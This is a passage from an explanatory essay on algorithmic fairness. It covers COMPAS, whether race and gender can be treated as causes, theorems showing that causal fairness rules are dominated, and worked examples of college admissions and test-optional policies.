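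The effect might also run the other way, because publicity about an unfair model can add to the pressure for change. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a model that American courts use to predict reoffending. Among defendants whom police did not arrest again within two years, the model had labelled Black defendants high risk 1.9 times as often as white ones. Narayanan says this investigation made a powerful case to the public, and notes that similar scrutiny led Amazon to scrap a CV screener and a British police force to change its risk tool. These were changes to models, however, and Narayanan thinks the argument over COMPAS's error rates drew attention away from the bigger question of whether a state should jail people for crimes they haven't committed. That is plausible, but it depends on a judgement about what people would otherwise have argued about.

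### What a single institution can do

Many people who run models would answer that they control only the decision, and that a lender, for example, can't desegregate a city. Fazelpour and Lipton accept part of this, pointing out that many people shaped the distribution of qualifications and outcomes over a long time, and that a decision-maker who can change only its own predictions can't end every disparity at once.

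This excuse is strong for a college that has to buy its predictions from a vendor. It is weaker for a college that sets its own entry requirements and could pay for tests, or for a hospital network that could send a screening van to a poor district. The person who builds the model may control only its predictions, but her employer usually controls more. Narayanan observes that researchers have put far less effort into studying outreach and its costs than into the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, although some now have formulas for comparing wider access with better prediction.

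Defenders of corrections also point out that people need help now. If a government fixed its primary schools tomorrow, the first children to start in them would not apply to college for more than a decade. A correction can reach people much sooner, as when American transplant centres restored waiting time that a race-based formula had denied Black kidney patients. Narayanan has heard colleagues give this reason for adjusting models instead of trying to change public opinion, but thinks this approach is a strategic mistake because the public will resist redistribution that it never agreed to. That is a good reason to argue for reform openly, but not to withhold a correction from this year's applicants. Correction and reform compete only if they draw on the same money, staff or goodwill, or if the claim that corrections weaken demand for reform is true.

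### Using evidence that depends on injustice

An institution that can't remove a barrier still has to decide what to do with the evidence the barrier produces. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) begins by comparing two systems for deciding where to send police. One forecasts crime from past records, and the other uses cameras spread evenly across a city to locate a violent crime that someone has just reported. Both send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, where segregation and disinvestment have concentrated crime, and both expose innocent residents there to more stops and searches. Yet many people feel that the forecasts are less fair.

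Loi and colleagues think the difference lies in why the evidence is informative. Their test is whether it would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice. To apply the test, one identifies the mechanism that connects the evidence to the outcome and, if that mechanism is part of an injustice, imagines the world without it. Camera footage passes because a camera would still record crimes in a just city. A neighbourhood's past crime fails if it predicts future crime only because segregation made the area poor. Records of pickpocketing at a busy station pass because crowds attract thieves in any society.

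After a failed test, Loi and colleagues recommend more caution about using the evidence to impose burdens on people, though not a complete ban. But they think the failure is an extra reason to use it to help people. If crime records identify a neighbourhood that injustice has made dangerous, the city should hesitate to send more patrols but has good reason to install street lights.

Their medical examples are closer to the decisions of a college or lender. Suppose a drug is scarce and works less well in patients with diabetes, which is more common in poor communities. The link between diabetes and the drug's effect is biological and would exist even in a just world, so a hospital may take diabetes into account. Now suppose the drug works less well in patients with low incomes because they miss follow-up appointments. That link would disappear if everyone could get to the clinic. Withholding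 the drug from these patients is harder to defend, and the hospital should offer them transport instead.

The test permits more than some critics of prediction models would like. A bank that used postcodes to refuse loans would fail it, because Loi and colleagues expect postcodes to lose their predictive value in a society without segregation. But people without jobs would struggle to repay loans in any society, so a bank could refuse an unemployed applicant even if he is out of work because of an employer's prejudice. The causal view condemned that refusal. A student who has learned no calculus would find first-year physics hard in a just world too, so a college could count her lack of calculus against her even if her school never offered it.

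The distinction between helping and burdening also becomes less clear when the good is scarce. An early warning system that uses a student's money troubles to offer her advice clearly helps her, while an admissions model that uses them to reject her is a burden. Loi and colleagues would have the college admit her and help with the money. But if the college has no money to give, it may have to reject either a student who will probably drop out for lack of it or another who would probably graduate.

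## Can race, gender or class be treated as a cause?

The causal corrections depend on what would have happened to an applicant if she had been of another race or gender. Some statisticians, lawyers and philosophers think this question has no definite meaning. If they are right, a college can't say what it means when it claims to have removed the effect of race.

### No causation without manipulation

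In statistics, the effect of a treatment on someone is the difference between what happens to her with it and what would have happened without it. A drug trial fits this definition well, since any patient could have had either the drug or a placebo. The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that race does not fit, because changing a person's race would change so much else that she would no longer be the same person. Holland shared this rule with another statistician, Donald Rubin, and it became known by the slogan "no causation without manipulation".

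Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, illustrates the problem with a 1984 comedy sketch. Eddie Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white make-up and walks around New York, where a shop gives him a free newspaper and a bank lends him $50,000 without asking for identification. The sketch depicts how people treat a man who looks white. It can't show how a white Eddie Murphy would have fared, because Murphy's education, humour and way of speaking all come from his life as a Black man.

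The slogan is too strict if it means that researchers must be able to manipulate a cause in practice. The moon causes tides, though nobody can move it. The economist James Heckman objected that Holland had confused the difficulty of measuring an effect with the difficulty of defining one, and Kohler-Hausmann agrees that practical limits don't settle whether race can be a cause. The deeper objection to treating race as a cause is that it may be impossible, even in imagination, to change race alone.

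### Gender and the choice of department

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, develop this objection for causal graphs. A causal graph relies on modularity, the assumption that one can change one causal link without changing the others. They think this fails when a feature helps make a category what it is. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms constitute a water molecule rather than cause it, and Sunday Mass is likewise part of what Catholicism is. One Catholic can skip Mass and remain a Catholic, but if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, it would be odd to calculate the effects of being Catholic as if the religion had stayed the same.

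Their main example is Berkeley, where women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. A simplified version with invented numbers makes the disagreement easier to see.

| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Share of each sex admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 800 | 200 | 50% |
| History | 200 | 800 | 20% |

The university admits 44% of men and 26% of women, although each department admits men and women at the same rate. In the usual graph, sex can affect admission directly or through the choice of department. The direct effect here is zero, so the university has an 18-point gap to close only if it considers the effect through choice of department unfair.

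Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would draw a different diagram. Where people think of maths as a male subject, being steered away from maths is part of what it means to be a girl. Department choice is then part of the category of gender, so the distinction between direct and indirect effects disappears. Equal admission rates within each department can no longer settle whether the university discriminated. To decide that, they think we still need a moral theory of how to treat people fairly, given what the category involves.

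This changes the correction, because the university now asks whether it is fair to offer so few places in the subject that women have learned to prefer, instead of how a woman would have fared as a man. It could move 150 places from maths to history, which would bring the admission rate to 35% in both departments and for both sexes, or try to change maths's reputation. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't propose these remedies, and someone who drew the usual graph could support them too. But on Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's reading, the university can't excuse the gap by saying that it comes from department choice and has nothing to do with sex.

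Their best argument compares sex to earlobes. Suppose an admissions officer rejects everyone with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. That is irrational and unkind, but it isn't the same kind of wrong as rejecting women, because earlobes have no wider significance in society. If sex were only a bodily trait, rejecting women would be the same kind of wrong as rejecting people with attached earlobes.

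This account explains convincingly why sex discrimination is a special wrong, but it is less convincing as an argument that sex can't be a cause. The social meaning of a trait can make its effects matter without making them impossible to define. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also leave open how to decide which features constitute a category. Without a test, a critic could count almost any inconvenient variable as part of gender.

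### Which other world, and starting when?

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) considers the claim that a university would not have rejected Nora if she had not been Latina. On one standard account, this is true if, among the worlds where she isn't Latina, the university admits her in those most similar to ours. But many worlds are similar to ours in different respects.

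The invented college has the same difficulty. Suppose again that the biased test and poor schooling each lower B students' scores by five points. An applicant from B with a raw score of 105 would still have 105 if only the group on her form were different, but 110 if the test had also treated her as a member of A, and 115 if she had gone to A's schools as well. The facts about her don't determine which of these worlds is most similar to ours.

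Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, answers that people share a mental model of how the world works, so they mostly agree on such comparisons. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people see society from different positions and may not agree. They also doubt that Nora's race could change while everything else about her stayed the same, unless race is merely a biological trait, a view they consider scientifically outdated. They recommend that anyone who uses such a counterfactual first state what they think race is and what makes two worlds similar.

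*Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (Rahmattalabi and Xiang, 2022) points out that if an attribute such as gender dates from conception, almost everything a college or employer can measure comes after it and may be one of its effects. Comparing people who are alike on these later variables can hide discrimination. Suppose interviewers take ten points off every woman's score, and the firm hires everyone whose final score is above 70. Women and men with the same final score have the same chance of a job, so an analyst who compares them finds no discrimination, even though a woman has to perform ten points better than a man to be hired. The analyst could leave out every later variable, but then, as with the law school data, there is little or nothing left to analyse.

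### Changing what the decision-maker sees

The most common reply is to study the decision-maker. A researcher can't change an applicant's race but can change what an employer believes it to be, as Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a famous experiment of this kind, in which researchers sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names. CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

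Rahmattalabi and Xiang apply the idea to decision models and call a process fair if E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = 0. Y(1) is the decision an applicant would get if the decision-maker perceived her as a member of the group, Y(0) is the decision she would get otherwise, and E is the average over applicants. The analyst has to specify when the perception happens and what prompts it, since a name and a postcode may have different effects. The analyst can then hold fixed everything that came before that moment.

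Without an experiment, she also needs four assumptions:

- One applicant's perceived group doesn't affect another's result. This fails if a recruiter who has just seen three excellent women hesitates to choose a fourth.
- The data distinguish all the groups that the employer treats differently. Records that list only men and women can't reveal how an employer treats non-binary applicants.
- Applicants with similar records include members of both groups. If all the women have doctorates and all the men have only master's degrees, nobody can separate the effect of gender from that of education.
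- No hidden differences between the groups remain once the analyst has allowed for earlier facts. Observational data can't confirm this.

Choosing a later moment makes the last assumption more plausible, but Rahmattalabi and Xiang acknowledge that the analyst can then no longer detect earlier discrimination. If the college ranks applicants by raw test scores and never learns their groups, perceived group has no effect on its decisions. The college therefore passes the check for discrimination, even though B gets only 22% of the places because the admissions test is biased.

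In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) doubt that researchers can isolate even the perception of race. They imagine a society that believes in witches. When a woman in a pointed hat mutters and waves a stick, onlookers see a witch casting a spell. Without the hat, they see a woman talking to herself. The hat also changes what they think the stick is for, so the two scenes differ in more than whether the woman is a witch. Similarly, studies have found that names associated with Black Americans prompt beliefs about income and criminal records. A researcher who wants the effect of race alone must decide whether those beliefs are part of perceiving race or something separate to hold constant.

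Despite this criticism, the CV experiment still shows that the names caused the difference in callbacks, because the researchers assigned the names at random. It does not establish how much of the difference came from employers' beliefs about class, or whether it is acceptable to act on those beliefs. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that researchers can test for discrimination, provided they defend their answers to both kinds of question.

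### Stating the assumption openly

Mossé and colleagues agree that race is a social construction but argue that it can still be a cause. They compare it to colour. Suppose a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Turning a red object blue always changes its exact shade too, for instance from crimson to cyan, but redness still causes the bird to peck. "Red" is a coarser description of the same cause than "crimson". On their account, race is likewise a coarser description of more specific natural and social features, and changing it means changing some of them.

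The comparison is imperfect because the bird treats all reds alike. Employers may react differently to a change of name and a change of school, so a modeller has to state which features make up race and which changes count. In the two-department example, modellers who count subject choice as part of gender will attribute the 18-point gap to gender, while those who don't will find no effect. The method of Mossé and colleagues clarifies this disagreement but doesn't settle it.

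*The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism* (Loftus, 2024) argues that causal models are tools and should be judged by whether they are useful for a given purpose. Classical mechanics is wrong near the speed of light but good enough for steering a car. Loftus, a co-author of *Counterfactual Fairness*, adds that doubts about whether a variable called "race" measures anything coherent apply equally to ordinary prediction models. But Loftus concedes that the objection about manipulation applies specifically to causal models, and that conclusions based on untestable assumptions need a clear warning. *Causal Humility* (2026) proposes similar standards for fairness claims, including disclosure of any assumption that could materially change the result.

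Openness of this kind helps researchers and regulators argue about a model, but it is less useful to a rejected applicant, who can read what the college assumed her life would have been like if she were of another race but cannot check whether that is right.

### Studying school funding instead of race

Another reply is to study the specific conditions that race or class exposes people to. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow describe race as a "bundle of sticks", including name, neighbourhood and dialect, which researchers can study one at a time. Kohler-Hausmann objects that each stick may have its effects only because of the others in the bundle. This is a good reason not to add up the separate effects and call the total "race", but it gives little reason to doubt that a badly funded school harms its pupils.

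Tang and colleagues want fairness research to measure "social determinants" as well as protected attributes. A social determinant describes a place, institution or policy that several people share, and it varies largely because of social forces such as public investment. If the determinant is an average over the people in an area, the area's boundaries must not depend on those people's characteristics. School funding per pupil in a postcode area qualifies. Race doesn't, because it belongs to an individual. The postcode itself doesn't qualify either, because it is only a label, and a government can't improve it the way it can improve schools.

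Tang and colleagues object to graphs with an arrow from race to education because the arrow stands in for things like neighbourhood wealth and access to institutions. The calculation then changes the person's race when it should change her surroundings. They propose comparing a model's results across areas with different levels of deprivation, much as researchers now compare them across races. This requires better data, since Adult, a standard dataset for testing fairness methods, has no addresses.

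The objection about manipulation mostly doesn't apply to school funding or neighbourhood, because governments can change school budgets and families can move. Tang and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which moving to a different neighbourhood improved people's physical health. Class can also be partly manipulated. Researchers could give money to randomly chosen poor families, although the money wouldn't immediately change their accents or connections.

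Still, social determinants can't entirely replace protected attributes. If a teacher marks Black pupils down, data on school funding won't reveal it, because the white pupils in the same class have the same funding. Tang and colleagues leave discrimination within schools out of their model of college admissions, but acknowledge that it matters. Neighbourhoods are also hard to represent, because a person's income affects where she lives and where she lives affects her income, and the usual causal graphs don't allow loops.

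### Corrections that don't require another identity

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, keep the person's race or gender fixed and ask what else would have had to be different for her to succeed. In their example, a firm hires everyone from the majority group but hires minority applicants only if they have certain qualifications. A minority applicant has one way to get the job and a majority applicant has two, which is unfair whether or not anyone can imagine them swapping groups. In the college example, the threshold on raw scores is about 114, so an A student's skill and luck must add up to about 114 and a B student's to about 124. To work this out, the college needs to know how the test treats each group, but not who the B student would have been in A.

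Most of the corrections discussed so far can also do without a counterfactual about identity.

| Correction | What the college has to know | Does it require imagining another identity? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual or path-specific fairness for race or gender | What the applicant's record would have been with a different race or gender | Yes |
| Ten extra points on a biased test | How B students score compared with equally skilled A students | No |
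| Less weight on noisy grades | How closely grades track skill in each group | No |
| Deduction for retaking a test | How much luck adds with each attempt | No |
| Extra points for lack of test preparation | How much preparation raises scores | No |
| Equal shares of places for each group | How many people in each group applied | No |

Even counterfactual fairness avoids the problem if group B is a type of school, because a student could have gone to a different one.

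Test preparation is the clearest example of a cause that a college can study directly. The college could offer a free course to a random half of the people planning to take its test. If the course raised their scores by six points on average, the college would have a reasonable estimate of how much similar applicants lose by not preparing, without a theory of race or gender. It would still have to find out what the course had taught. If students learned only exam technique, adding six points to the scores of those who missed the course would give a better estimate of their skill. If students learned maths, those who missed the course would know less, and the extra points would compensate them for that rather than improve the estimate.

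## Do causal fairness rules help the people they are meant for?

Suppose the doubts about race as a cause were settled and a college knew exactly how each applicant would have scored in another group, so that it could enforce a causal fairness rule perfectly. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that if the college wants both graduates and diversity, some other policy would almost always give it more of each.

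### Two families of rules

One family of rules limits the effect of decisions on disparities between groups. These rules depend on how an applicant would do if the college admitted her, so they take account of rejected students who would have graduated.

| Rule | What has to be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual predictive parity | Among rejected applicants, the share who would have graduated if admitted |
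| Counterfactual equalised odds | The admission rate among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and the rate among those who would not |
| Conditional principal fairness | The admission rate among applicants who share certain chosen features and would have the same outcomes if admitted and if rejected |

The other family of fairness rules limits the effect of a protected attribute on decisions. It includes counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness, the two rules the causal corrections are based on.

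### Why efficient policies are thresholds

To compare policies, Nilforoshan and colleagues value each applicant at her chance of graduating if admitted, plus a bonus λ if she belongs to a target group that the college wants better represented. Someone who cares only about graduation sets λ at zero. Someone who sets it at 0.25 is indifferent between a target-group applicant with a 50% chance of graduating and an applicant outside the group with a 75% chance.

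A policy is Pareto dominated if another policy needs no more places, is at least as good under every stakeholder's λ, and is better under at least one. It is strongly dominated if every stakeholder prefers the other policy. A policy is efficient if no other policy dominates it.

People who place different weights λ on diversity still rank applicants from the same group the same way, because λ adds the same amount to each of them. If the college rejects a target-group applicant with a 70% chance of graduating and admits another with a 60% chance, swapping the two produces more graduates on average and leaves diversity unchanged, so everyone favours the swap. Once no such swaps remain, the college is using a threshold within each group. People can then disagree only about how far apart the thresholds should be.

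### A rule that lowers both graduation and diversity

Counterfactual predictive parity can harm the disadvantaged group it seems meant to protect. In a hypothetical example, a college has 80 places and 200 applicants, and the applicants from the target group went to worse schools.

| Chance of graduating if admitted | Majority applicants | Target-group applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 30 |
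| 60% | 40 | 40 |
| 30% | 10 | 30 |

If the college admits the 80 strongest applicants, 30 of them from the target group, it can expect 72 graduates. Among the applicants it rejects, 54% of the majority would have graduated but only 47% of the target group, so the policy breaks the rule. The college can comply by replacing ten of its strong target-group students with ten majority applicants from the middle row, which makes both shares 52.5%. It can then expect 69 graduates, the most possible under the rule, and has only 20 target-group students.

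The rule averages over everyone the college rejects, including weak applicants far below the threshold. The target group has more of these applicants, which lowers its average and makes the college look too lenient towards it. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that every policy satisfying this rule is strongly dominated if the target group has a lower average chance of graduating and both groups' chances follow curves of a certain standard type. A lower average is also the usual reason for wanting to help the group. When these conditions don't hold, an efficient policy can sometimes satisfy the rule.

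### What "almost always" means

The main theorem covers the other rules. It assumes that stakeholders agree on how to rank applicants within each group and on which applicants are worth admitting. Applicants' values must also vary smoothly, without many people tied at exactly the same value. For conditional principal fairness and path-specific fairness, the features the rule uses to compare people must divide them into a finite number of categories, with enough overlap between the groups. Under these conditions, for almost every possible pool of applicants, every policy that satisfies one of the rules is strongly dominated.

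The reason is easiest to see for counterfactual equalised odds. An efficient college with two groups sets a threshold for each, but once it has set one, the number of places fixes the other. It therefore has one free choice, while the rule requires equal admission rates across the two groups both among future graduates and among everyone else. The college can usually meet the first condition by moving the thresholds, but it would meet the second as well only by coincidence. The invented college had the same problem when it equalised true positive rates.

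"Almost every" means that such coincidences are possible but have probability zero if the pool of applicants is drawn from a smooth range of possibilities, just as an infinitely fine dart has zero probability of hitting the exact centre of a target. Adding a few applicants just above a threshold would break the coincidence. The phrase doesn't describe how much better the other policy is, and a policy can be strongly dominated by one that produces only one extra graduate in a million.

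The argument doesn't depend on the rule being causal, and Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalised odds. Such rules have attracted lawmakers. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018, extended in 2023) mentions an Idaho bill, which never passed, that would have required equal error rates from the models courts use before trial.

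### When fairness requires a lottery

A second theorem concerns the strictest version of path-specific fairness. Under this version, for every set of applicants with identical records, the college must admit the same share as it would have if their group had been different along the unfair paths. If all paths count as unfair, this is counterfactual fairness.

Suppose the record contains only an applicant's group, A or B, and a test score, high or low, and that anyone might have had either score in the other group. Suppose also that A's high scorers have the best chance of admission, say 90%. As members of B, some of them would have scored high and others low. The fairness rule therefore requires the average chance for B's high and low scorers, weighted by the share of A's high scorers who would have had each score, to be 90% too. Since nobody's chance exceeds 90%, B's high and low scorers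 must both have exactly that chance. A's low scorers would also have scored either high or low in B, so their chance must be 90% as well, and the college has to admit everyone with the same probability.

Unaffected features are those that the attribute doesn't influence along the unfair paths. The theorem requires that any record could have turned into any other with the same unaffected features. Under this condition, a fair policy can depend only on those features. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and age were unrelated to race, it could select by age but not by test score.

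This result seems at odds with the earlier example, in which the invented college added ten points to B's test scores. That correction was counterfactually fair without being a lottery, because the test lowers every B student's score by the same amount, so each score has exactly one counterpart in the other group. The residual method for the law schools relied on the same assumption. Nilforoshan and colleagues recognise the exception but expect it to be rare, because the effects of race on test scores probably vary from person to person.

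*Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters, 2023) describes a college where grades equal ability plus a known bias and some luck. If a student's luck in one group is even slightly less than perfectly correlated with the luck she would have had in the other, a counterfactually fair college has to ignore grades altogether. It can't even subtract the known bias and admit the students with the highest adjusted grades.

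They also show that the same rule can be too weak. A firm might use applicants' age and gender to guess who will take parental leave, and reject those applicants. Future leave doesn't cause anything in an application, so changing whether an applicant will take it wouldn't change the firm's decision. The firm therefore passes a test of counterfactual fairness with respect to leave.

### The simulated college

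Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants to a college with room for half of them. A third belonged to a target group with fewer educational opportunities, which lowered their preparation and test scores. The simulation's equations imply average scores of 51 for the target group and 60 for everyone else. The college saw only each applicant's group and test score. λ was 0.25.

The best policy under each of the five rules was strongly dominated. Counterfactual fairness required a lottery, and so did path-specific fairness, even though the only path treated as unfair ran from race through educational opportunity to the test score. The loss from using a lottery can be roughly estimated from the equations.

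| Policy | Target-group students admitted | Of whom graduate | All graduates among those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 16,700 | 8,300 | 31,000 |
| Top-scoring half of each group | 16,700 | 11,000 | 38,500 |
| Best chance of graduating, whatever the group | 8,700 | 6,500 | 39,500 |

The lottery is worse than taking the top half of each group, but it admits almost twice as many target-group students as a college that looks only at chances of graduating, and more of them graduate. Nilforoshan and colleagues warn that causal rules may harm the groups they were designed to protect. This is true of the lottery only when it is compared with a better way of helping those groups. Predictive parity is more troubling, because in the 80-place example it left the target group worse off than having no rule at all.

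The policy in the second row equalises admission rates and needs no causal graph. Enouen, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference*, reran the simulation and confirmed that an efficient policy can have equal admission rates. They also proposed a looser causal rule, under which a policy must not make the gap between the groups' graduation rates wider than it would be if the college didn't exist. Many efficient policies meet this rule, but Enouen and colleagues acknowledge that it guarantees nothing to individuals. The rule is also easy to meet when one group would be far behind without the college.

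### How much depends on exact equality

A rule can also avoid the theorems by allowing a small difference between groups. In the 80-place example, a tolerance of seven percentage points would let the college admit its 80 strongest applicants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reply that the spirit of their criticism also applies to approximate rules.

That seems right for a very small tolerance, but a larger one can remove the need for a lottery. Suppose one in ten applicants would have had the opposite score, high or low, in the other group. Strict path-specific fairness would require a lottery. If the rule instead allowed an applicant's chance of admission to differ by up to ten percentage points between the two groups, the college could admit every high scorer and no low scorer. So a college could reasonably treat the theorem as an argument against exact equality and keep an approximate version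 of the rule. The approximate rule would constrain the college more if group membership changed many people's scores unpredictably.

### Whether everyone wants the same two things

The theorems also depend on stakeholders agreeing about who is the better applicant within each group. In the simulation, the better applicant is the one more likely to graduate if admitted. But rejected applicants can graduate elsewhere. By the paper's equations, admission raises a typical target-group applicant's chance of a degree from 38% to 50%, but a very well-prepared applicant's only from about 92% to 95%. A stakeholder who wants as many people as possible to get degrees would often prefer the typical applicant, even if both belonged to the target group.

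The theorem would still apply if everyone ranked applicants that way. If only some people do, fewer policies are dominated, because a policy is dominated only when everyone agrees that another is better. Someone who values a fair procedure for its own sake might also prefer a causal rule to every policy that produces more graduates and more diversity.

Jørgensen and colleagues accept that a college should pursue its goal efficiently, but they would first correct the goal. They ask which features the college could legitimately use even if they correlate with group. The goal is fair if a college that already knew those features would gain nothing by also learning an applicant's group. Correcting the goal this way is, in effect, a way of choosing λ. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants for 50,000 places, treating the test score as the legitimate feature led to a bonus of 0.07 for minority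 applicants.

| | Original goal | Corrected goal |
|---|---|---|
| Minority students admitted | 11,057 | 13,114 |
| Minority students graduating | 5,067 | 5,461 |
| All students graduating | 25,670 | 25,573 |

The policy gave minority students 2,057 more places and reduced the total number of graduates by 97. The number of minority graduates rose by only 394, about one for every five extra places, so whether the policy helped depends partly on what happened to the students who dropped out. The method still requires a moral judgement about which features are legitimate. If the college treats graduation itself as the legitimate feature, its original goal is already fair and there is no bonus.

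### The cost of blocking each path

A college that rejects a full causal correction might still block one path. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measure what this does to a model's predictions. They distinguish the direct effect of an attribute, its indirect effect through later features, and a "spurious" effect through features associated with the attribute but not caused by it, such as age. They train neural networks with different combinations of these effects removed and compare the errors. The increase in error from removing one effect depends on which others were removed first, so they average it over all six possible orders.

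For the Florida court records, accuracy means how well the model ranked defendants by risk. Removing the indirect effect of race, which runs through criminal history and the current charge, lowered accuracy by about 12% and narrowed the gap between the groups' average predictions by 5%. Removing the spurious effect, through age and sex, lowered accuracy by 6% and narrowed the gap by 3%, a slightly larger reduction in the gap for each unit of accuracy lost. Removing the direct effect barely lowered accuracy.

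In data on credit card defaults, removing the indirect effect of gender reduced accuracy by 5% and narrowed the gap by 1.5%. The direct and spurious effects were so close to zero that removing them made no detectable difference. In a model of salaries based on American census data, removing the indirect effect again reduced accuracy the most, while removing the direct effect narrowed the gap the most relative to the accuracy lost.

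Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. They suggest that studies finding little tension often enforced rules such as equalised odds, which a perfect predictor would satisfy. Their estimates of the accuracy lost by blocking each causal path can help an employer or a court, since American employment law may allow a practice that disadvantages a group if the business needs it. But accuracy here means agreement with recorded outcomes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the 12% came from predicting police behaviour. A small loss of accuracy is also no evidence that a path is unfair, and a lender that blocked only the paths with the smallest losses might leave the worst discrimination in place.

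### What the college owes an applicant

Defenders of causal rules can object that all these comparisons count totals, whereas a college owes fairness to each person. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* connects measures such as counterfactual fairness to the egalitarian standards that might justify them, and those standards needn't favour the policy that produces the most graduates. A student rejected because of a biased test has a complaint even if the college admitted many others from her group.

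This is a good reason not to judge a rule by totals alone, but it is a poor defence of the lottery, because the lottery ignores her ability as well as the bias. Individuals also don't always do better under a fairness rule. Corbett-Davies and colleagues discuss screening for diabetes, where there are enough tests for everyone. If early treatment is worth fifty times the cost of a test, patients should be tested if their risk is above 2%. Equalising screening rates between groups with different risks would mean testing some people who would be better off untested, or missing some who need the test. College places are different because they are scarce, so admitting one applicant means rejecting another.

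The law may also rule out the policies that outperform the causal ones. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2023, American colleges may not explicitly consider race in admissions, although they may consider an applicant's account of how race affected her life, and may seek economic or geographic diversity. They therefore cannot set separate thresholds by race or use a correction that adds points for race. They could still use either method with groups defined by income.

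How much a real college would lose by following a causal rule is still disputed, because the theorems set no minimum loss and the simulations of colleges use invented equations. The loss depends heavily on whether a student would have had the same luck if she had belonged to another group, which no college can observe. Even if the loss were known, people would disagree about how much to accept.

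## Should a requirement that some people cannot meet be dropped?

A college can also change which facts it asks applicants for. American colleges have argued for years about whether to require SAT and ACT scores. Critics say the requirement keeps out students who can't pay for the test or get to a test centre. Defenders say a score may be the only way for a brilliant student from an unknown school to get noticed, and both claims can be true of the same college.

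Most colleges suspended their test-score requirements when the pandemic closed test centres, and few have restored them. A count by the group FairTest found that only 161 of 2,247 colleges require a score for the 2026–27 admissions cycle (Washington Times, 2026). The most selective colleges, however, are restoring the requirement. Columbia will be the last of the eight Ivy League universities to do so, for 2027–28, according to EdSurge's *College Admissions Testing is Returning to Mixed Reactions*. More than 1,300 academics at the University of California, which ignores scores altogether, have signed letters asking for tests to return.

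### Access and information

Garg and colleagues work out when dropping a test helps. In their basic model, some students can't take the test, and access to the test is unrelated to skill. The college estimates each applicant's skill with the Bayesian formula described earlier and admits those with the highest estimates.

Their Theorem 2 covers the case in which everyone can take the test. Dropping it lowers the average skill of the students admitted from both groups, because the college has less evidence about applicants. Highly skilled students become less likely to get in, and among the most skilled, the gap in admission chances between equally skilled A and B students widens. B's share of the places rises if the test was much less informative about B than about A, and falls if the test was making up for poor evidence elsewhere in B's files.

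In the invented college, the test makes up for B's noisy grades. Dropping it cuts the standard deviation of the college's estimates from 8.2 to 7.1 for A and from 7.6 to 5.0 for B, which leaves few B students with estimates high enough to get a place. Even if the test were somewhat noisier for B, with a noise variance of 150 instead of 100, dropping it would cut B's share of the places from about 42% to 31%.

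Theorem 1 adds access barriers. If everything else stays the same, dropping the test raises B's share when access among B students is below a certain threshold and lowers it when access is above that threshold. Each group has a similar threshold for the average skill of its admitted students. These thresholds depend on A's access and on how informative every feature is for both groups, so no single threshold applies to all colleges.

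The table shows the invented college with places for 10% of all students. Everyone in A can take the test.

| Test policy | B students who can take the test | B's share of places | Average skill of class | Average chance of a place for B students with a skill of 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | All | 46% | 113.8 | 92% |
| Required | Two thirds | 36% | 113.2 | 63% |
| Required | Half | 30% | 112.9 | 48% |
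| Dropped | Any number | 31% | 110.8 | 48% |

Dropping the test raises B's share only if fewer than about 52% of B students can take it. At that point the college has to choose between a larger share for B and a stronger class, because the class is still about two points weaker without the test.

When half of B can take the test, B students with a skill of 130 have the same average chance of admission under both policies. Requiring the test gives those who can take it a 95% chance and the others none, while dropping it gives them all a 48% chance. A college might prefer the more equal policy, since the students who can't take the test are probably the poorest.

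A college that cared only about skill would never drop this test. Even if nobody in B could take it, a class drawn entirely from A would average 111.4 in skill. This result depends on the college having only one other feature and on that feature being noisy.

### Who goes without a score

To see how much depends on the other features, Garg and colleagues fitted their model to records of students who enrolled at the University of Texas at Austin between 1992 and 1997. They measured students' skill by their college grades after the first year, and grouped them by whether their high schools served richer or poorer families. High school class rank was a much noisier guide to those grades for students from the poorer schools than for students from the richer ones. Test scores were slightly less noisy for students from the poorer schools.

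The researchers then simulated 10,000 applicants, half of them from poorer schools, for 1,000 places. All the students from richer schools took the test, but only 40% of those from poorer schools did. They based that figure on Californian data, in which students from the poorest 40% of families were 38% as likely to take the SAT as those from the richest 40%.

| Other evidence | Which 40% of students from poorer schools take the test | Average grade of class, with test → without | Poorer schools' share of places, with test → without |
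|---|---|---|---|
| Class rank | A random 40% | 3.38 → 3.33 | 24% → 36% |
| Class rank | Those with the best prospects | 3.42 → 3.33 | 41% → 36% |
| First-year college grades | A random 40% | 3.66 → 3.74 | 29% → 52% |
| First-year college grades | Those with the best prospects | 3.76 → 3.74 | 52.5% → 52.4% |

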